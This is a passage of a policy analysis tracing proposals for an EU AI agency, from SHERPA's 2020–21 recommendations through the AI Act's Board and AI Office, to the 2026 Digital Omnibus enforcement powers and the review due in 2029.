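Finally, SHERPA wanted the Board to adopt the Agency's operating principles. This would have made the least difference, because a commitment to independence would do little while the Board's chair controlled its agenda and had to consent to its rules.

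### The case for a lighter body

The Commission's design had advantages. National authorities would investigate companies and order them to fix or withdraw their systems, so it was reasonable for them to agree on common practice. They would know which parts of the Act caused difficulty, and might follow guidance more readily if they had helped to write it. Because the Commission would chair their meetings, their advice would go directly to the institution that could update the list of high-risk uses and settle disputes between countries.

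The Board would also be quick and cheap to set up. Under the draft, it would be in place three months after the Act entered into force, well before most of the rules applied. A new agency would need premises, a director and staff, and SHERPA's proposal for one still needed a full impact assessment and a cost estimate. Legislators could reasonably start with a small board and expand it if it proved too weak.

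The Commission intended to partly address the lack of outside expertise by creating an expert group, although the draft Act did not mention one. A Commission official told member states about this plan in October 2021, in slides presented to a Council working party (Gross, 2021, *Proposal for AI Act*). The group would have met part of SHERPA's second recommendation, but without a basis in the Act, it would have depended on the Commission's continued support.

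These arguments work better for a forum that coordinates national authorities than for an independent watchdog. The Commission also wanted to speed up the development and use of AI in Europe, and its financial statement presented trustworthy AI as a contribution to that goal. A Commission chair could have been reluctant to raise criticism that might slow adoption. Saving money was a weaker argument, since five support staff were very few for a law covering so many industries.

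### Other views in 2021

The EU's data protection bodies shared SHERPA's concern about independence. The EDPB and the EDPS adopted *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) on 18 June. In a press release, the EDPB (2021) summarised their objection that the Commission's "predominant role" would conflict with the need for a body free from political influence. The two bodies wanted the Board to have more autonomy and be able to act on its own initiative.

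They also had an interest in the outcome. SCL's *EDPB & EDPS want ban on automated recognition of human features* reports that they wanted data protection authorities to become the national supervisors under the Act, which would have given those authorities most of the seats on the Board. Their criticism of the chair is still worth taking seriously because they have experience coordinating the enforcement of EU law.

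Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had significant concerns about the draft, including its enforcement system and the risk that uniform EU rules would prevent member states from adopting legitimate AI policies of their own. Independence was not the main problem for them. They noted, for example, that the ban on social scoring depended on whether authorities used data in the "context" in which it had arisen, a term the draft left unclear. The Board might have to clarify it, but its guidance would be only advisory, as would guidance from SHERPA's Agency. Greater independence could have made the Agency's guidance more credible, but authorities and companies would still have been free to ignore it.

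In *Foundations for the future*, Stix (2021) wrote that a European AI agency could be a coordinator, an analyser, a developer or an investigator, or could combine these roles. Stix treated the proposed Board as an example of a coordinator, which helps its members share work and agree on a common approach. Besides coordinating, SHERPA's Agency would have analysed risks and developed assessment criteria, but it would not have investigated companies.

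Stix argued that a coordinating body tends to promote whatever its members already agree on, that members with more resources can dominate the result, and that with 27 member states it may react slowly in a crisis. These problems would have affected the Board more than the Agency, which was to have its own scientific committee and secretariat. Stix also thought the EU might well create an AI agency within ten years, and warned that institutions are hard to change once they exist. That is a reason to be careful about starting with a weak board and expanding later, because its members may resist giving up control to a stronger body.

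### Whether SHERPA influenced the proposal

No available evidence shows that SHERPA influenced the proposal. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission credits the High-Level Expert Group, public consultations, workshops and an outside study, but does not name SHERPA. The project's reply was one of 1,215 contributions to the White Paper consultation. Stahl and colleagues present their article as a contribution to the debate and do not claim that it changed the proposal.

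SHERPA's Agency design had little time to influence the Commission's proposal. SHERPA published the terms of reference on 30 October 2020, and by 16 December the Commission's internal scrutiny board was already examining the impact assessment. The board gave a negative opinion, then approved the assessment in March 2021 after the Commission had revised it substantially. Officials could have used SHERPA's work during the revision, but there is no sign in the published account that they did.

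The similarities between SHERPA's proposal and the Commission's are weak evidence that SHERPA influenced the Commission, because both drew on the same sources. SHERPA had revised its terms of reference in light of the White Paper and a draft report from Parliament, and the Commission was responding to its own and Parliament's earlier work. Prohibitions, checks on high-risk systems and sandboxes were all common ideas by 2020. The evidence would be stronger if the Commission had adopted something distinctive to SHERPA, such as its scheme for appointing the management board, but the Commission's draft contained nothing of the kind.

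## The bodies the EU created and the continuing case for an agency, 2022–2026

In November 2022 the two members leading the European Parliament's work on the AI Act came close to SHERPA's idea. They proposed replacing the Board in the Commission's draft with an AI Office that would have its own legal personality, funding and staff. The final Act of 2024 also relies on an AI Office, but one inside the Commission. In 2026 legislators authorized that office to inspect and fine the companies behind certain AI systems, powers that SHERPA had not proposed for its Agency.

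### Why the Office ended up inside the Commission

DIGITAL SME's *The case for an EU AI Agency* describes and supports the negotiators' plan. The alliance, which represents small technology firms, acknowledged "budgetary concerns" but did not give a figure or say who had raised them.

The work at EU level also grew during the negotiations. The 2021 draft had no specific rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which companies can build into many systems. According to *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a policy brief from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Parliament and the Council rushed such rules into the text after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Commission alone enforces them, so it needed staff to supervise companies as well as a forum for advice. It set up the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, six months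 before the Act entered into force. A new agency would have taken longer. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority, founded in June 2024, needs about four years to become fully operational.

Most of the objections to an agency concern EU digital regulators in general, so they can only suggest why this plan failed. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, reports that EU institutions and national governments were reluctant to give up regulatory powers, and that governments did not want to pay for a costly new body. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, add that Ireland wanted to protect its role as host to most of the big US platforms, and that Germany wanted to protect its division of powers between federal and state authorities. They also point out that the Commission has 76% fewer staff than it needs to supervise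 the largest platforms under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. A government could reasonably doubt that a second body would be easier to staff.

EU law was a further obstacle. In its 1958 Meroni judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU institutions may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, not wide discretion over policy. The court relaxed this rule in 2014, allowing an agency some discretion within precise limits. The doctrine would hardly have affected the advisory Agency that SHERPA proposed, but it matters for any agency that can fine companies.

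### The four bodies in the final Act

The Act's EU-level structure has four parts, which Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, describe in detail:

- the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models and belongs to DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy;
- the Board, with one representative of each member state, which advises the Commission and national governments;
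- an advisory forum of companies, civil society groups and academics;
- a scientific panel of independent experts, which supports the Office and, on request, national authorities.

The Office has no legal personality, and DG CNECT's management plan guides its priorities and resources. Enforcement stayed mainly national, except for the rules on AI models. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) calls this a hybrid model.

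### The powers added in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved more enforcement to the Commission. The AI Office became the only supervisor of two groups of AI systems:

- systems based on a general-purpose AI model, if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model;
- systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, or are themselves one. These are services with more than 45 million users in the EU that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act, its law on online content.

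The first group has exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for AI related to products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, and for AI used in critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. They are also responsible for certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

The Office can investigate by demanding information, ordering a company to explain its system, and inspecting business premises. Its inspectors may copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company obstructs the inspectors, the national authority must help them, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the planned measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection is needed.

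Before finding a breach, the Office must send the company its preliminary findings. The company can offer commitments, which the Office may make binding. Otherwise the Office can order changes, withdraw the system from the market or impose a fine. The Act's maximum fines are €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, whichever is higher. Lower limits apply to smaller firms. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

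For each day that a company refuses an inspection or ignores an order, the Office can also charge it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover in the previous financial year. A company with a yearly turnover of €3.65 billion averages €10 million a day, so its penalty could reach €500,000 a day, or €15 million after 30 days. For a large developer, this could make a long refusal more expensive than cooperation.

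These powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, the latest step listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. Because that source tracks legislation rather than individual cases, it cannot show whether the Office has opened any investigations.

The Office can still enforce only a limited set of rules. Most of the Act's bans have applied since February 2025. On 2 December 2026, a new ban took effect on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. On the same day, a grace period ended for providers of generative AI systems already on the market, who must now mark their systems' output as artificial. The requirements for high-risk systems, which were the core of the 2021 draft, start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI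 in regulated products.

### Who would supervise a hiring tool

Suppose a tool based on a general-purpose model ranks job applicants and gives older people unfairly low scores. Recruitment is a high-risk use and is not among the exceptions, so who supervises a hiring tool depends on who built it.

| Who built the tool | Who supervises the developer | Who supervises an unrelated employer that uses it |
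|---|---|---|
| The model's developer, or a company in the same group | AI Office | National authority |
| An unrelated company that licenses the model | National authority | National authority |
| Any company, if the tool is part of a very large online platform | AI Office | National authority |

If the model's developer built the tool, a national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act. The Office then has four months to announce an investigation or explain why it will not open one. If an unrelated company built the tool, the national authority would itself normally investigate that company. In both cases, the national authority would also check whether the employer had used the tool properly, so a complaint in the first case could involve both the national authority and the AI Office.

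SHERPA's Agency would have had the same role whoever built the tool. It could have given the national authority criteria for judging the rankings and advice on what to do, but it could not have demanded the developer's data or imposed a fine.

The new division puts companies that control both the model and the product under a supervisor that already knows the model. But it corresponds poorly to how much harm a tool could do. The AI Office would oversee a model developer's tool even if few people used it, while a national authority could remain responsible for a tool that half the country's employers rely on. In either case, the high-risk rules would not apply until December 2027. A tool already on the market by then would be exempt until its design changed significantly, although public authorities that use such tools, and their suppliers, must comply by August 2030.

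### Delays in the member states

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many were late. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey of public documents, found that about a week before the deadline, 13 of the 27 had announced no authorities and 21 had not yet submitted a national law to implement the Act. The other 14 countries had a known plan, but the Bulgarian and German plans did not have their governments' official backing.

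The survey gives three causes. French authorities reportedly could not agree on how to divide the work. Luxembourg's parliament was still examining a bill the government had submitted months earlier, and early elections had slowed decisions in Germany. Most known plans spread market surveillance (checking systems already on sale) among several existing bodies.

One of SHERPA's interviewees had worried about the funding of national regulators, but many countries had trouble even naming them. By March 2026 the Commission's public list had single points of contact for only eight member states, according to Marcelin, though some of the other 19 may have chosen authorities that were not yet listed. The EU's legislators cited delays with national authorities and technical standards as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

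### How far the EU has filled SHERPA's gaps

SHERPA had criticised the Board proposed in 2021 for its dependence on the Commission, and legislators largely fixed this. One of the national representatives now chairs the Board, and the AI Office attends without a vote. But the main power at EU level now lies with the AI Office, which the Board can criticise but not direct. The Office is part of the Commission and is less independent than the national authorities, which have a legal duty to act independently that the Commission does not have.

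The advisory forum and scientific panel are the closest match to SHERPA's proposals. The forum includes the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and the standards body CEN. The panel has up to 60 members, who must be independent of AI providers. Novelli and colleagues argue that the two bodies overlap and that the panel's expertise reaches the Board only indirectly, through the non-voting AI Office. SHERPA had wanted more permanent seats for EU bodies, but the European Data Protection Supervisor went from full member of the Board in the 2021 draft to observer.

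There is still no clear equivalent to the Agency's enforcement benchmarks. The Commission publishes guidelines on what the Act requires, and the Board tries to make national practice more uniform, but neither quite sets a standard for how thoroughly an authority should investigate. The Board also cannot overrule a national authority, whereas its counterpart in privacy law can settle disputes between authorities with binding decisions. Novelli and colleagues worry that some governments could exploit this weakness to use facial recognition against legitimate protest.

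The EU has made more progress on risk alerts. The scientific panel can warn the AI Office about systemic risks from general-purpose AI (large-scale dangers such as threats to public security). Providers of high-risk systems that the Office supervises will report serious incidents directly to it. The Office must then promptly inform the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. It does not have to inform the other countries where people use the system, which SHERPA's alert service was meant to reach.

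### Later arguments for a separate body

DIGITAL SME wanted an agency that could train national authorities and make binding decisions on technical standards and regulatory sandboxes. It also wanted the agency to help small firms find funding and investment. Its argument about expertise resembles SHERPA's, but an agency that helped companies raise money while supervising them would have a conflict of interest.

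Bassini (2023), in *Which Governance for AI?*, argues for a dedicated AI authority in each member state, not for an EU agency. Existing regulators each deal with only part of the problem, as a privacy authority does with personal data and a competition authority with markets. A dedicated body could take a wider view and help them cooperate, as long as they kept their own powers. Bassini concedes that it is unusual to create a regulator for a technology instead of a market. The argument supports better coordination, but 27 new authorities could still interpret the Act differently.

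Pavlidis (2025) argues in *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency* that a stronger EU-level agency could make policy more coherent, improve risk assessment and support international cooperation. Pavlidis also sees it as a way to secure the EU's digital sovereignty, its ability to control its own technology and rules. SHERPA had used most of these arguments in 2020, but had presented its Agency chiefly as a protector of ethics and human rights.

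By 2026 the main argument for an agency was that the Commission was vulnerable to political pressure. Zenner and Koomen note that the Commission enforces digital laws while negotiating with other countries on trade and security. In 2025, after US tariff threats, it delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act. It could come under similar pressure when it supervises American AI companies.

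Bruegel uses a simple game to explain why independence might help. In the game, the EU would lose more from a trade war than it gains from enforcing its rules. If the US is certain to retaliate, the Commission therefore does better to give in. An independent agency would enforce the rules anyway. A tariff would then hurt the US without stopping enforcement, so the US should eventually drop the threat. But if a US government retaliated regardless, the EU would be worse off than if it had given in.

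Empirical support for independence is modest. Bruegel cites a study of competition authorities in 30 OECD countries, in which legally independent authorities had a better reputation for the quality of their work. Other research found that the benefit disappeared when governments kept control in practice. Bruegel also acknowledges that there is no evidence so far that the Commission has enforced its digital laws incorrectly.

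Zenner and Koomen want to start with a forum of existing regulators. The EU would then turn its Health and Digital Executive Agency into a Digital Enforcement Agency during the 2028–2034 budget period, and later change its treaties to make enforcement fully independent. Converting an existing agency could save money and avoid some of the resistance to new bodies, but the agency now manages EU funding programmes and would need very different staff to investigate AI developers.

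### The case for building on existing bodies

The legislators behind the Digital Omnibus argued that supervision would be more coherent if the same office oversaw a model and the products its developer built on it. The Commission already supervised very large platforms under the Digital Services Act. This strongly supports having one supervisor at EU level, but an independent agency could do this if it took over all these powers. Zenner and Koomen also doubt that having the AI Office and the platform teams together in the Commission has helped much so far, since they have struggled to coordinate on shared problems such as deepfakes.

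Bruegel has a better reason to leave the AI Act with the Commission for now. The rules are still changing, and a transfer would take away the specialists the Commission needs to revise them. Bruegel recommends an independent agency for the Digital Services Act only, and expects the case for an AI agency to improve as the law settles. It estimates that the Digital Services Act agency would need 200 to 250 staff to supervise 21 platforms and search engines. Enforcement on this scale would cost far more than the small support staff planned for the Board in 2021.

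Novelli and colleagues support parts of both positions. They recommend strengthening the existing system by merging the forum and the panel, creating a hub to coordinate EU bodies and giving the Board a way to correct national decisions. Yet their first proposal is to turn the AI Office into a decentralised agency, like the European Medicines Agency, to protect it from the Commission's political priorities. They warn that such an agency could become isolated or pursue its own aims, and suggest regular evaluations and a matching unit in the Commission to monitor it.

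There is little sign that SHERPA shaped this later debate. Novelli and colleagues cite none of its work, and neither DIGITAL SME nor Bassini mentions the project. Pavlidis does not mention it in the article's abstract.

### The review due in 2029

The AI Act leaves the question of an agency open. Under Article 112(3), the Commission must report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. The report must assess how enforcement is organised and "the possible need for a Union agency to resolve any identified shortcomings", according to the European Commission's *Article 112* page. The Digital Omnibus did not amend this article.

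The Commission must assess the need for an agency, but it does not have to propose one. It will be judging whether to give up some of its own powers, though it must take account of the views of Parliament, the Council and the Board. By 2 August 2028 it must also report on whether the AI Office needs more powers and resources. Because this review comes first, the Commission could respond to weak enforcement by enlarging the Office before it considers an agency. It must submit a further report on enforcement by 2 August 2031 and, where appropriate, again attach a proposal that deals with the need for an agency.

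The postponement of the high-risk rules will leave less evidence for the 2029 report. Under the original timetable, the Commission would have had three years of experience with the rules for uses such as recruitment. It will now have 20 months for those uses and a year for AI in regulated products.
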